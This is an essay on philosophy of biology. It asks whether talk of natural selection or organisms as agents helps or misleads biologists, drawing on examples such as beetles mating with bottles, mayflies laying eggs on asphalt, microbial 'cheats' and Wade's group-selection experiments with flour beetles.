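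Okasha (2019), in *Reply to Dennett, Gardner and Rubin*, said that he and Dennett differ in emphasis. According to Veit, this meant that Okasha is neutral about how much of nature consists of adaptations, while Dennett thinks design is everywhere. Okasha still held that biologists should avoid treating natural selection as an agent, because this makes evolution seem directed. His objection was not that selection lacks beliefs and desires, which Dennett also accepts.

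Dennett and Okasha seem to disagree about more than emphasis. Dennett's method of presuming that a trait has a purpose will usually be right if nearly every conspicuous trait is an adaptation. If many are not, a biologist who uses it will spend a lot of time looking for purposes that don't exist. How common adaptations are and whether talk of Mother Nature misleads the people who use it are both empirical questions, and Dennett and Okasha can expect different answers to them even if they agree about everything that natural selection does. Veit sides with Okasha and judges that talk of selection as an agent probably does more harm than good, though it may help beginners learn the theory.

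### Whether Mother Nature needs beliefs

Von Bülow shares Dennett's general view of stances but argues that the intentional stance, which attributes beliefs and desires, is more elaborate than reasoning about natural selection requires.

He first tries to make the idea work. It cannot cover all of life at once, because a Mother Nature who makes foxes better at catching rabbits and rabbits better at escaping foxes would have conflicting goals. So he considers a single population and compares Mother Nature to a farmer breeding animals. She "wants" organisms that reproduce better than others of their kind. She may also "believe" that good eyesight aids survival and that survival aids reproduction, and therefore "want" good eyesight. For a population in a dark cave, she "believes" that eyes waste resources and "wants" them small or absent.

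For von Bülow, Mother Nature "believes" that keen sight helps simply in that keen-sighted animals leave more offspring on average. The belief would be false if poor-sighted animals left more by luck, perhaps because lightning kept striking the others. He says this could happen among a few animals, but hardly among great numbers over many generations. Her settled beliefs are therefore always true, and she "simply does what she 'desires' to do". Since nobody has to explain a trait by saying that she wrongly thought it would help, a biologist can leave out the beliefs and just say that the trait spread because it helped.

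He underrates luck. Every new mutation begins in one or a few individuals, so even a useful one can easily be lost by chance. By a rule of thumb that goes back to J. B. S. Haldane in the 1920s, a new variant that raises its bearers' fitness by 1% has only about a 2% chance of establishing itself in a large population, and usually disappears by accident. In small populations, slightly harmful variants sometimes take over. Mother Nature's settled "beliefs" can therefore be wrong, but this gives Dennett little support. A person's false belief explains a pattern of behaviour, as when someone who thinks the shop is shut stays at home and tells her friends not to go. When a useful variant dies out by chance, calling this a false belief adds nothing to the explanation.

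Dennett could answer that he never required beliefs in any deeper sense. In his 1993 reply he says that we can always give up intentional talk, even about people, and describe only physical mechanisms, but that we should keep it because it illuminates something. In 1987 he had gone further, arguing that human purposes derive from natural selection, so that selection's own purposes are the original ones. Von Bülow sees no need for this, since a process without purposes could produce creatures that have them.

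Von Bülow proposes a "selection stance" in place of Mother Nature. Someone who adopts it regards a process as sorting items by some quality, and expects items with more of that quality to become more common in the long run. The quality need not be reproductive success. Von Bülow suggests applying the stance to genetic algorithms (computer programs that breed solutions to a problem), to the immune system's selection of antibodies and to animals learning by reward. He admits he has not made the stance precise, and calls his arguments against Dennett persuasive at best.

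Von Bülow also concedes that one cannot see from the selection stance why feigning a broken wing helps a bird reproduce. To see that, one has to consider what the display is for and what the predator will believe when it sees it. These are questions about birds and predators, and one can answer them without imagining anything about Mother Nature. If von Bülow is right, selection-as-designer reasoning gets its results largely from organism-as-agent reasoning. Harvey's question can also be asked without a designer, since asking what good one-way valves would do an animal leads to the same experiments.

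### Selection and Bayes' rule

Von Bülow looked for Mother Nature's beliefs in what selection does to a trait. A better place to look is the make-up of the population. The formula for the spread of spiny cacti extends to any number of types. If *xᵢ* is the present share of type *i* and *wᵢ* its fitness, its share in the next generation is

*xᵢ′* = *xᵢwᵢ* / *w̄*

where *w̄* is the average fitness, each type counting in proportion to its share. Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to revise the probability of a hypothesis *Hᵢ* after seeing data *D*, has the same form:

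*P*(*Hᵢ* | *D*) = *P*(*Hᵢ*) *P*(*D* | *Hᵢ*) / *P*(*D*)

| In Bayes' rule | In selection |
| --- | --- |
| Probability of the hypothesis beforehand | Present share of the type |
| How probable the hypothesis makes the data (its likelihood) | Fitness of the type |
| Overall probability of the data | Average fitness |
| Probability of the hypothesis afterwards | Share in the next generation |

Suppose that 1% of a population has fitness 1.1 and the rest have fitness 1. The average is 0.01 × 1.1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.001, so the fitter type's share in the next generation is 0.011 / 1.001, or about 1.1%. Now suppose that one coin in a hundred lands heads 55% of the time and the others are fair. Someone picks a coin at random, tosses it once and sees heads. The probability that she has the biased coin goes from 1% to 0.0055 / 0.5005, which is the same 1.1%. (A fitness can be greater than 1 and a probability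 can't, but this makes no difference because only the ratios between types matter.)

The mathematician Marc Harper described this likeness in 2009, in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, and extended it to cases where fitness depends on what the rest of the population is doing. Some populations have a stable mixture of types that rare newcomers cannot invade. As a population near such a mixture moves towards it, the distance between its current mixture and the stable one shrinks, according to a standard measure for comparing sets of probabilities. One can read that distance as the information the population has yet to acquire.

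The shared formula proves very little by itself, because it also describes how money grows in savings accounts, which nobody would call learning. If an account holding 1% of someone's money pays 10% interest while the others pay nothing, it will hold about 1.1% of the money a year later.

Learning requires something to learn about, such as the weather. Suppose the rare type has fitness 1.1 in wet years and 0.9 in dry ones, while the common type always has fitness 1. These are the biased coin's ratios for heads and tails (0.55 / 0.5 and 0.45 / 0.5). One wet year and one dry year together multiply the rare type's odds, its share divided by everyone else's, by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. If wet and dry years are equally common, the rare type slowly declines, just as equal numbers of heads and tails are evidence against the coin being biased. It spreads only if more than about 52.5% of years are wet. The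 proportions of the two types therefore carry information about past weather, even though no plant has a record of it. These proportions are the best candidate for a belief of Mother Nature's.

Real populations depart from Bayes' rule in at least two ways. Mutation keeps producing new types, whereas Bayes' rule never adds a hypothesis to the list. And in a sexual species parents do not pass on their combinations of genes intact, so a successful combination may break up in the next generation. In *Algorithms, Games, and Evolution* (2014), Erick Chastain, Adi Livnat, Christos Papadimitriou and Umesh Vazirani assumed small fitness differences and showed that gene frequencies in a sexual population then change as if each gene were a player in a game, with its variants as the available moves. All the players receive the same payoff, the organism's fitness. Each follows a rule that computer scientists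 call multiplicative weights, which makes a move more likely in proportion to how well it has been doing. The following year Reshef Meir and David Parkes found that one of the paper's assumptions about how genes combine was inconsistent with the population's actual dynamics. They also found that a more general version of the result holds without that assumption and without small fitness differences.

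Computer scientists like multiplicative weights because it comes with a guarantee. Over many rounds, a player who uses it does nearly as well, on average, as if she had known from the start which single move would turn out best.

Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry went further in *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016), arguing that evolution can generalise from the past as a learning system does, because selection also shapes the way organisms develop. Suppose a lineage has lived in many places. Some favoured long legs and others short ones, but all favoured front and hind legs of the same length. Selection may then favour a pattern of development in which a single mutation lengthens or shortens all four legs together. When the lineage meets a place that favours a length it has never had, its mutations will tend to produce animals that can walk, because the mutations are still random but their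 effects are not a random sample of all possible bodies. This qualifies Dennett's concession that selection merely filters. The generalisation helps only if the new place resembles the old ones in the relevant way. If a new place favoured long hind legs and short front ones, the lineage would be worse prepared for it than before this pattern of development evolved.

In 2025, the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank used the Price equation, which describes exactly how a population average changes, to write natural selection, Bayesian updating and the usual methods of training neural networks as special cases of one formula. This makes it easier to apply mathematical results from one field to another. But a formula that covers so many processes can't show that any of them has a purpose, so it doesn't make natural selection more like a designer.

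None of these results gives natural selection a representation of future conditions. A hundred wet years in a row would raise the wet-weather type from 1% of the population to more than 99%, and it would still be the majority 46 years later even if every one of those years were dry. A person who had considered only the two coins would be equally slow to change her mind. But she could also have considered the possibility that someone would swap the coin after a hundred tosses, and if a friend warned her of the swap, she could act on the warning before it happened. A population cannot use a forecast, because plants that would do well in the coming drought gain no advantage from this while the rain lasts, and they become rarer if their resistance to drought reduces their reproduction.

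The same holds for features that improve evolution itself. Sex greatly sped up evolution once it existed, but it did not arise because of this later benefit, as explained in a New York Review of Books piece on Dennett. To explain its origin, biologists have to look for something else it did at the time.

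## Errors that come from treating organisms as agents

People are unlikely to attribute motives to a cactus, but with animals, and especially humans, they can easily slip from "this behaviour evolved because it raised fitness" to "this animal is trying to raise its fitness". The first statement is an ultimate explanation, while the second, taken literally, is a proximate one and is usually false.

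### What evolved and what the animal is after

Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, argue that organisms execute adaptations rather than maximise fitness. An animal inherits mechanisms that selection shaped over many generations, and these mechanisms produce its behaviour in response to what it perceives. Selection has no further influence on what the animal does in a particular situation. The behaviour often suits the situation because the situation resembles those in which the mechanisms evolved, but nothing guarantees this.

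Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a woman called Susan who salts her eggs. Someone who thinks that people pursue fitness will ask how the salt helps Susan reproduce. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what evolved mechanism, if any, makes people like salt, and how it matched the body's need for salt and the chances of finding any in the Pleistocene, the epoch of ice ages that ended nearly 12,000 years ago. Counting Susan's children might answer the first question. For the second, a researcher would want to know such things as whether people crave salt more when they are short of it, and the answer could be informative even if the salt does Susan no good.

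Evolved mechanisms can include goals in the ordinary sense, and Tooby and Cosmides suggest "stay warm" and "protect your infant" as likely examples. They think no evolved mechanism has fitness as its goal, and that such a goal is probably impossible to build into any computational system. The second claim seems too strong, since a man could decide to have as many descendants as possible and donate sperm at every opportunity. But he would find it hard to work out which daily choices served this goal. An animal trying to stay warm finds out within minutes whether it is succeeding, whereas he would not know the result until his grandchildren had grown up, if then.

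Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, restated the argument in a 2007 essay. People like sugar and fat because their ancestors often lacked calories, and those who liked rich food left more descendants. Taste buds have not changed since, but a scoop of ice cream has more sugar, fat and salt than anything those ancestors ate. Yudkowsky compares the taste bud to a Phillips screwdriver, which doesn't reshape itself to fit a slotted screw because its purpose existed only in its designer's mind.

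He separates several things that the word "purpose" tends to run together. Taste buds exist because of what they did for people's ancestors. As a mechanism, they are sensors connected to the parts of the brain that learn which foods to seek out. Their effect today, in rich countries, is often that people overeat. Fitness explains why the mechanism exists, but it is not something the mechanism measures. (Yudkowsky exaggerates when he says that nobody who deliberately aimed at fitness would eat a cookie unless starving. One cookie makes no detectable difference to how many children anyone has.)

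The same confusion can affect how researchers test claims about adaptation. In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, Symons (1990) accuses Paul Turke of equating natural selection with mere differences in reproduction. Symons objects that fitness is not a count of actual offspring, and that calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about its history. If he is right, finding no link today between liking sugar and having more children would not count against the view that the liking is an adaptation. A positive link would not establish that view either, because people who can drive might have more children than people who can't, even though humans did not evolve to drive.

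### Beetles on bottles and mayflies on roads

The difference between an animal's goal and the effect that selection favoured is easiest to see when the animal's surroundings change faster than its species can evolve. A cue that used to lead the animal to a mate or a good place to lay eggs may then lead it somewhere useless or fatal, which biologists call an evolutionary trap.

In September 1981, near Dongara in Western Australia, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw male jewel beetles trying to mate with empty beer bottles. According to Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle*, the males fly a metre or two above the ground looking for the large, flightless females. Gwynne and Rentz put four of the squat bottles, called stubbies, on open ground where passing males could see them. Within half an hour, two of the bottles had attracted beetles, according to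 the result quoted in KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013). Six males mounted bottles in all, and none left until the researchers pulled it off. One male stayed on his bottle while ants bit his genitals. According to WGBH's copy of the story, the males were not attracted by beer, since the bottles had long been dry and the males didn't gather at the open end.

Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, suggested that the male beetles were responding to the colour of the glass and to small bumps on it, which reflect light much as the pitted surface of a female does. Their two-page note about a handful of beetles shows that such bottles attract males, but they could not determine from four bottles of the same kind whether the colour or the bumps mattered more.

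If we assume that the male wants offspring, we will expect him to give up on a bottle fairly soon, and certainly when the ants arrive. Instead he stays, as we would expect if we assumed that he wants to mate with anything large, brown and glossy with a dimpled surface. This second assumption still treats him as an agent with a goal, but it bases the goal on what he responds to rather than on why that response evolved.

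Such a crude rule could easily have evolved. In Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, Gwynne explains that males lose little by an occasional mistake because sperm takes little to produce. Suppose, to use invented figures, that mating takes an hour and that a careful male first spends six minutes checking that he has found a female. If finding females takes no time, a careless male can mate with ten in ten hours and a careful one with about nine, so selection favours carelessness. Now suppose that half the objects are bottles, and that a careless male spends an hour on each. He mates with only five females in ten hours. The careful male still mates with about eight, because each female takes him 72 minutes, including six spent checking a bottle. Selection would now favour care, but care could spread only over generations, and only if some males inherited a tendency to check.

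Gwynne adds that he has never heard of a female making a mating error, because females have more to lose. But having more to lose doesn't protect animals from every kind of trap. Mayflies lay their eggs in water, but *Why Do Mayflies Lay Their Eggs en Masse on Dry Asphalt Roads?* (Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics, 1998) describes females laying them on roads, where the eggs cannot survive. Adult mayflies live for a few days at most, so a female that makes this mistake may leave no offspring.

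The trap works because mayflies find water by its reflected light, which vibrates mostly horizontally, and dry asphalt polarizes light in the same way. Kriska and colleagues offered mayflies a choice of test surfaces in the field and compared the light from a road with the light from the mountain creek where the insects had hatched. Darker, smoother asphalt polarized light more strongly and attracted more mayflies.

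Horváth and Varjú (2004), in *Why Do Mayflies Lay Eggs on Dry Asphalt Roads?*, reject two other explanations. The first is that mayflies gather over the road because they use it as a landmark, but mayflies never lay eggs on their landmarks. The second does not explain why they so often lay on completely dry asphalt. A bridge can lead the insects to the road. Egri, Pereszlényi and colleagues (2017), in *How can Asphalt Roads Extend the Range of In Situ Polarized Light*, studied *Ephemera danica*, a mayfly whose females fly upstream along a creek before laying. When the females reach a bridge that carries an asphalt road, they can turn and follow the road instead.

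Some people reply that these animals do pursue fitness, but with mistaken expectations. The mayfly is doing what would most increase her expected number of offspring if the shiny surface were water. A chess computer likewise can't directly determine whether it will win, so it scores positions and picks moves that lead to high scores. When it loses, nobody concludes that it wasn't playing to win. On this view, organisms behave as they do in order to maximise expected fitness, and they do this by executing adaptations.

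This reply is correct as an ultimate explanation, just as it is for the honeybee that "wants" the queen's offspring reared, but it doesn't show that fitness is the animal's own goal. If one may choose the mistaken expectations after seeing what the animal did, any behaviour counts as an attempt to maximise fitness. One way to test the reply is to correct the expectation. A person walking to a shop they believe is open turns back on learning that it is shut. People who use contraception know that it prevents children, and many use it for life. No false belief explains their behaviour, so the better explanation is that they want sex, comfort or a small family, not fitness, and that these wants evolved or grew out of wants that did.

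### A purpose for every trait

A biologist who keeps motives and evolutionary history apart can still go wrong by assuming that every trait has a purpose. In 1979, Lewontin and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould accused many of their colleagues of this. They compared organisms to St Mark's Basilica in Venice, where the round arches that support a dome leave tapering triangular spaces between them, known as spandrels. Putting a dome on such arches creates these spaces whether or not the architect has a use for them, but the mosaics that fill them fit so well that a visitor might think the spaces were made for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin argued that many features of organisms are likewise by-products, or spread by chance. They complained that biologists divide an organism into traits, invent a purpose for each, and, when one explanation fails, invent another instead of asking whether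 the trait has a purpose.

One of Gould and Lewontin's cases was an experiment that David Barash published in 1976. He placed a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs of mountain bluebirds while the resident males were away, once before the females laid and twice afterwards. The returning males attacked the dummy, and to some extent their own mates, most fiercely the first time. Barash reasoned that it makes sense for a male to be most aggressive before the eggs are laid, because a rival could still father them. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might have learned that the dummy was harmless. Barash could have tested this by showing some males the dummy for the first time after their mates had laid. Another team ran a modified version of the experiment with eastern bluebirds and did not find the behaviour Barash had described.

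Barash proposed a sensible purpose, and other birds do guard their mates. But he mistakenly treated the fit between his results and a good strategy as a test of that strategy, when an explanation involving no strategy fitted the results equally well. The same risk arises when researchers add a constraint to the clutch-size calculation after a failed prediction. Researchers can avoid this mistake by designing experiments that could also support explanations without a strategy, such as habituation, chance or a side effect of another trait.

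In 2004 the biologist Richard Francis used the phrase "Darwinian paranoia" for the tendency to see reasons, plots and strategies behind every evolutionary outcome. Godfrey-Smith took up the phrase in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), where he calls the agential view of evolution "something of a trap". He admits that it helps biologists think in some contexts, but argues that people's skill in reasoning about agents developed for dealing with other people and is hard to stop using once they have begun. A biologist who has explained one trait by a clever plan may find explanations without a plan disappointing, and if the plan turns out to be wrong, she looks for a better one.

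Veit supports the psychological part of this warning with a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel. They showed adults a short film in which two triangles and a circle move in and out of a larger rectangle, and the viewers described the shapes as having intentions and goals. Veit also mentions the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, who uses an orangutan puppet called Kevin in his lectures to make the audience feel that Kevin is aware of them. People evidently attribute goals readily, but a strong impression of agency need not lead to a false conclusion, since audiences know that Kevin is a puppet and biologists know that genes have no plans. Showing that it does lead to false conclusions would require cases from research.

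### Godfrey-Smith and Dennett on who benefits

In a 2011 review, Dennett called *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* the best book in the philosophy of biology that he had read in a long time, but complained that it lacked the "parade of Bad Examples" he had expected. He wanted to see cases in which agential thinking had led biologists into fruitless research or blinded them to a simpler truth. He did find such examples in Francis's book, but thought that most of them relied on a rhetorical trick he calls "rathering", in which a writer claims that something is not so, but *rather* something else, although both could be true. For example, saying that a worker bee eats eggs because of her hormones rather than because egg-eating evolved for a reason would treat a proximate and an ultimate explanation as rivals.

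Dennett also noticed that Godfrey-Smith uses agential language himself. Godfrey-Smith writes of activities that a higher level of organisation "suppressed", and of one member of a group "dealing with this problem" by preventing the others from reproducing. Dennett did not object to these phrases, but asked how Godfrey-Smith distinguishes them from the ones he condemns. He thought anyone studying the contest between transposons (stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome) and the genes that keep them in check would be astonished to hear that thinking about strategies was a disorder.

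Godfrey-Smith recommends asking instead what will happen if a certain mutation appears in a population that is in a certain state. Dennett agrees that one can reason like this without treating anything as a beneficiary, but compares it to theorising with both hands tied behind one's back. He regards *cui bono?*, or "who benefits?", as central to all evolutionary thinking.

Godfrey-Smith objects to describing evolution itself as a contest between agents. In his reply, he said that he had not been attacking adaptation, optimality or natural selection, and conceded that his book had perhaps not made its target clear. If evolution is somebody's pursuit of a goal over thousands of generations, that somebody must last that long, at least in the form of copies. Individual birds and people don't, and sexual reproduction doesn't copy them. So a biologist who looks for the agent behind evolution will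 tend to settle on genes, because the metaphor requires something that lasts, even though selection does not.

He also conceded that his book contains no tally of how often agential thinking has helped or misled biologists. He said that only such a tally could refute someone who defends it purely as a habit that has worked so far. But people also use agential thinking to explain how evolution works in general, and he argued that it can mislead them there.

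He took his example from a 2009 paper by Jeffrey Fletcher and Michael Doebeli. In a population of asexual microbes, some carry a gene *A* that makes them release a useful chemical, others carry a gene *B* that does the same by a different route, and the rest carry neither. No microbe can carry both, because the combination is lethal. Carriers of *A* always live beside carriers of *B*, and microbes with neither gene live beside each other. To use invented numbers, suppose a microbe leaves 5 offspring if it neither gives nor receives help, making the chemical reduces that number by 1, and a neighbour's chemical increases it by 3. Both genes then spread, because carriers of *A* and of *B* leave 5 − 1 + 3 = 7 offspring each, while the others leave 5.

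Carriers of *A* help only carriers of *B*, and vice versa, so the help never reaches other copies of the gene that causes it. In the usual selfish-gene account, a gene for helping others survives because the help does reach those copies. Someone who thinks that a helpful gene must be looking after its own copies would expect *A* to die out. According to Godfrey-Smith, we can describe *A* and *B* as selfish partners once we know the outcome, but this adds nothing to the fact that they live side by side and help each other.

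The example counts against the slogan that a gene must benefit its own copies, but it doesn't undermine Dennett's question. Carriers of *A* do benefit, because their neighbours always help them. A carrier of *A* that took its neighbour's help for granted would do best to stop making the chemical, and would then leave 5 + 3 = 8 offspring. But no microbe in this population can leave 8, because those that don't make the chemical have neighbours that don't make it either. People making a choice ordinarily assume that their neighbours will stay the same whatever they do, and a biologist who applies this assumption to microbes will predict the wrong outcome. Godfrey-Smith's question about the mutation avoids this mistake because answering it requires the biologist to say who the mutant's neighbours will be.

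This dispute therefore leaves organism-as-agent reasoning about a bird's clutch largely unaffected. A female's choice among clutch sizes is a question about optimality, which Godfrey-Smith accepts, and it doesn't require supposing that an agent has been pursuing a plan since great tits first evolved.

### "Cheats" among bacteria

Veit set out to provide the bad examples that Dennett had asked for. He took them from research on microbes, where biologists use "cooperator" for a cell that makes something useful to its neighbours and "cheat" for one that benefits without contributing. He argues that the word "cheat" makes biologists less likely to notice that such cells might do some good.

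One example concerns the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which Veit wrongly describes as a eukaryote (the group that includes plants and animals). In a container of still broth, oxygen is plentiful only near the surface. Mutants that produce a kind of glue stay attached to their daughter cells after dividing, and together they form a mat across the surface. Making glue slows a cell's multiplication. Before long, new mutants appear in the mat that make no glue, so they multiply faster than the rest while still getting the oxygen. As they spread, the mat weakens and collapses. Anyone who regards the mat as a cooperative venture will see these mutants as ruining it.

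In 2010 Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr suggested that the cheats might also be the mat's means of reproduction. Glue-making cells are stuck in place, but a cell without glue can swim off and settle elsewhere. If some of its descendants regain the ability to make glue, they can form a new mat. The cheats would then work much like eggs or seeds, which carry on an organism's lineage after its body dies.

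Katrin Hammerschmidt, Rainey and colleagues tested this idea in an experiment published in *Nature* in 2014. They propagated many groups of the bacteria under conditions that rewarded groups for persisting. In one treatment, each group reproduced through its cheats, so its lineage alternated between mats and free-swimming cells. In the other, the researchers removed the cheats, and mats produced new mats directly. Veit reports that groups did better in the treatment that used the cheats. The *Nature* paper also reports that group fitness became separate from cell fitness in this treatment, so a group could become better at leaving new groups without its cells becoming better at multiplying. This did not happen without the cheats. Some lineages also evolved a switch between the two kinds of cell, a simple form of development.

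The experiment shows that cheats can serve as a group's means of reproduction. But the researchers imposed the life cycle by choosing which cells to carry over, so the experiment leaves open whether cheats played this role when the first multicellular organisms evolved.

Veit's other case is *Myxococcus xanthus*, a bacterium that hunts in swarms. When food runs out, the cells gather into a mound called a fruiting body, and some become spores that survive until conditions improve. In a 2006 *Nature* paper, Francesca Fiegna and her colleagues described a strain that could make hardly any spores by itself but did well when mixed with normal cells, whose efforts it exploited. A descendant of this cheat acquired a single mutation of large effect and could then form spores without help. The cheat had thus given rise to a better cooperator, which outcompeted both the cheat and the original cooperator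 and which the cheat could no longer exploit. Veit quotes the biologist Corina Tarnita, according to whom the mutation worked through new interactions between genes rather than simply reversing the old defect.

Tarnita concludes that biologists should speak of producers and non-producers instead of cooperators and cheats, which would leave them free to consider more hypotheses. Veit is sympathetic, but doubts that they will give up such established terms quickly. He also asks whether the mistake in the *Pseudomonas* case was to think in terms of agents at all, or only to call these particular cells cheats.

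The wrong label seems the better answer, because Rainey and Kerr's hypothesis is itself agential thinking, with the group as the agent. They asked how a mat could leave offspring and saw that the cells that destroy it could serve that function. The title of their paper includes the word "cheats", so the word evidently did not stop *them* from having the idea. A biologist who thought only about the interests of single cells might well have missed it, but could avoid that error by also considering the group as a possible agent.

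In the *Myxococcus* case, the label "cheat" may not explain the failure to predict the new strain. Tarnita observes that models of cooperation usually allow just two strategies and leave out new mutations. A model with only two types would have failed to predict the strain whether they were called "cooperator" and "cheat" or "producer" and "non-producer". Predicting it requires a model in which new types can arise. The neutral-sounding label "non-producer" can also mislead. The *Pseudomonas* cells that make no glue produce the next generation of mats, and a biologist who defines them by the absence of glue may overlook this, as may one who calls them "cheats".

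Nobody has shown that the word "cheat" delayed either discovery. Veit wonders why nobody thought of Rainey's idea earlier because it seems so simple to him in hindsight, but so do many good ideas, including some about things with neutral names. One could test the claim by giving two groups of biologists the same description of the mats, with "cheat" in one version and "cell without glue" in the other, and counting how many in each group suggest that the cells might start new mats.

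## Errors that come from treating selection as a designer

Human designers plan ahead, work for a client, look for the best solution and shape each thing they make. A biologist who calls natural selection a designer may assume any of this about selection and get the biology wrong. The title of Richard Dawkins's *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) guards against the idea that selection plans ahead, since a blind watchmaker can't see where the work is heading. But as Veit observes, Dawkins still treats selection as a sort of agent.

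### Benefits that have not yet arrived

Selection has no foresight, but it can produce traits that prepare an animal for the future. A squirrel that buries nuts in autumn benefits in winter, and squirrels inherit the habit because past winters killed more of those that stored too little. But selection can't favour a trait for being a necessary step towards something better.

The recurrent laryngeal nerve, which controls most of the muscles of the larynx, or voice box, takes a route that no planner would choose. Its fibres leave the brain in the vagus nerve, which runs down the neck, past the larynx and into the chest. On the left side, the nerve branches off near the heart, loops under the aorta and climbs back up the neck to the larynx. In a giraffe the detour adds several metres.

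The nerve's route is inherited from fish, which have no necks. Branches of a fish's vagus nerve run almost straight to the gills, each passing behind a blood vessel that serves the same gill. In the ancestors of land animals, one of these branches came to supply the larynx, while the vessel in front of it became part of the large arteries near the heart. As necks grew longer and the heart ended up in the chest, the artery drew the nerve down with it. An engineer who knew that long necks were coming would have moved the nerve to the other side of the vessel while the two were still millimetres apart. But each ancestor needed a nerve only slightly longer than its parents', which was a very small disadvantage.

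A direct route to the larynx can work. In fewer than one person in a hundred, the main artery to the right arm develops abnormally, and the right nerve then runs straight to the larynx. This arrangement has a drawback, because the misplaced artery sometimes presses on the gullet. The nerve also supplies the windpipe and gullet on its way up, and some opponents of evolution cite this in defence of the longer route. But a designer could have sent separate branches there without leading the nerve for the vocal cords around the aorta.

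Selection also does not preserve a harmful intermediate stage because of what could evolve from it. Suppose, with invented figures, that two mutations together raise a microbe's fitness by 10%, but the first alone lowers it by 2%. Each occurs once in a million births. Selection keeps removing carriers of the first mutation, so only about one cell in 20,000 has it at any time. In a population of a billion, that is still 50,000 cells, and one of their offspring will acquire the second mutation about every 20 generations. In a population of 10,000, this will happen about once in two million generations. The larger population acquires both mutations sooner because it produces more mutants, although selection acts against the intermediate stage in both populations.

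In Richard Lenski's long-running experiment with *E. coli*, one population evolved a new ability that depended on earlier mutations. Lenski started twelve populations in 1988 in a broth that contains glucose and citrate. *E. coli* normally can't use citrate when oxygen is present, but after about 31,500 generations, one population began to live on it. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski reported in 2008 that when they restarted this population from frozen samples of different ages, the ability evolved again more often from the later samples. Earlier mutations had evidently made the ability easier to acquire, but citrate can't explain why those mutations spread, because no cell could use it yet. Later work by Erik Quandt and colleagues suggests that one of them had helped the bacteria grow on acetate.

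Selection can improve a population's evolvability, which is its capacity to produce useful inherited variation. Six of Lenski's populations evolved much higher mutation rates. If one cell in a thousand has a DNA repair defect that makes it mutate a hundred times as often as the others, these cells will produce about 9% of all new mutations, including the helpful ones. Bacteria copy their whole genome when they divide, so when a helpful mutation spreads from a cell with the defect, the defect spreads too. In a sexual species, the reshuffling of genes would soon separate the two. The mutation rate later fell in at least one of Lenski's populations, as expected once most of the easy improvements had gone and harmful mutations mattered more.

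This restores only part of the designer metaphor. Selection can favour a high mutation rate because it has already produced useful variants, but not because a later challenge will require new ones. The same is true of the pattern of development that keeps all four legs the same length.

### Restraint for the good of the group

Calling selection the designer of a trait leaves open whom the trait is supposed to benefit. In *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour* (1962), the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that many traits benefit the group. He thought that animals keep their numbers low enough to avoid exhausting their food, partly by breeding less than they could. In his view, gatherings such as starling flocks at dusk let animals judge how crowded they are. Groups without such restraint would exhaust their food and die out, and more restrained groups would take over their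 land.

George Williams answered him in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). Sinervo (1997), in *Levels of Selection*, summarises two objections that Williams and others raised. One is that unrestrained individuals outbreed restrained ones in the same group. Suppose restrained birds leave one surviving offspring each and unrestrained birds leave 1.2. If unrestrained birds start at 1% of the group, they make up about half of it after 25 generations and 99% after 50. The other is that individuals are born and die much faster than groups form and die out. For restraint to persist, groups would have to die out, and restrained groups replace them, before unrestrained birds took over everywhere. Sinervo concludes that this is possible but would need very small groups and enormous differences between them, conditions that are rare in nature.

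Williams also proposed that biologists should assume the simplest form of natural selection unless the evidence clearly shows that it isn't enough. Goodnight (2005), in *Multilevel selection*, points out that biologists who follow this rule will never accept selection between groups while any lower-level explanation remains possible. He has done many group-selection experiments himself, but still calls Wynne-Edwards's account of self-regulating populations a dismal failure. The rule is a reasonable defence against inventing benefits to the group. It can't show how common group selection is, because biologists following it would credit individual selection alone even if group selection often favoured the same traits.

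The experiments on clutch size test restraint more directly. If great tits were limiting their clutches for the good of the group, parents given extra chicks should have left clearly more breeding offspring. Pettifor and colleagues found no clear increase in their ten-year study.

### Wade's flour beetles

Wade (1976), in *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, subjected red flour beetles to the strong selection between groups that Williams thought rare in nature. He started each population with 16 beetles and counted the adults 37 days later. Each treatment had 48 populations. In one, he split the adults of the largest population into as many new groups of 16 as he could, then did the same with the next largest, and continued until he had 48 populations again. In another, he started with the smallest population and worked up. In the controls, each population supplied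 the 16 founders of its own successor, so there was no selection between populations.

*The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that after nine rounds, the beetle populations Wade had selected for large size averaged 178 adults and those he had selected for small size averaged 20. The control populations had fallen from more than 200 adults to about 50. Wade attributed this fall to selection among individual beetles within each population. If he was right, selection reduced the control populations by three quarters, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of selection as a designer who looks after populations. Inbreeding may have contributed to the fall, since every generation started from 16 beetles. But the large populations had no more founders than the controls, so inbreeding doesn't explain why they stayed large.

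The populations that Wade selected for small size came closest to testing Wynne-Edwards's idea, because low numbers did help those groups leave successors. Wade and his colleagues found that differences in cannibalism accounted for part of the difference in numbers, whereas someone who imagined a designer might expect the females to lay fewer eggs. Flour beetles eat one another's eggs and pupae, and this tendency is partly inherited. Giray, Luyten and colleagues (2001), in *Physiological Bases of Genetic Differences in Cannibalism Behavior*, describe strains of a related species that kept their different rates of cannibalism for more than two decades without any selection to maintain them.

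Yudkowsky retold Wade's beetle experiment in 2007 as a warning to people who expect evolution to find the solutions they would like themselves. The warning is sound, but cannibalism was only one cause of the small populations. Wade also found differences in fecundity, development time and body weight. His procedure favoured anything that kept numbers low, whether the beetles produced fewer young or ate more of them.

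Other species have responded to group selection as Wade's beetles did. Goodnight lists twelve laboratory studies, on beetles, rats, hens, plants and microbes, and all of them found a significant response. The responses were also larger than the classical models suggested. One reason is that in these models, members of successful groups usually mixed before forming new groups, which removes most of the differences between groups that selection could act on. Wade instead founded each new population from a single old one.

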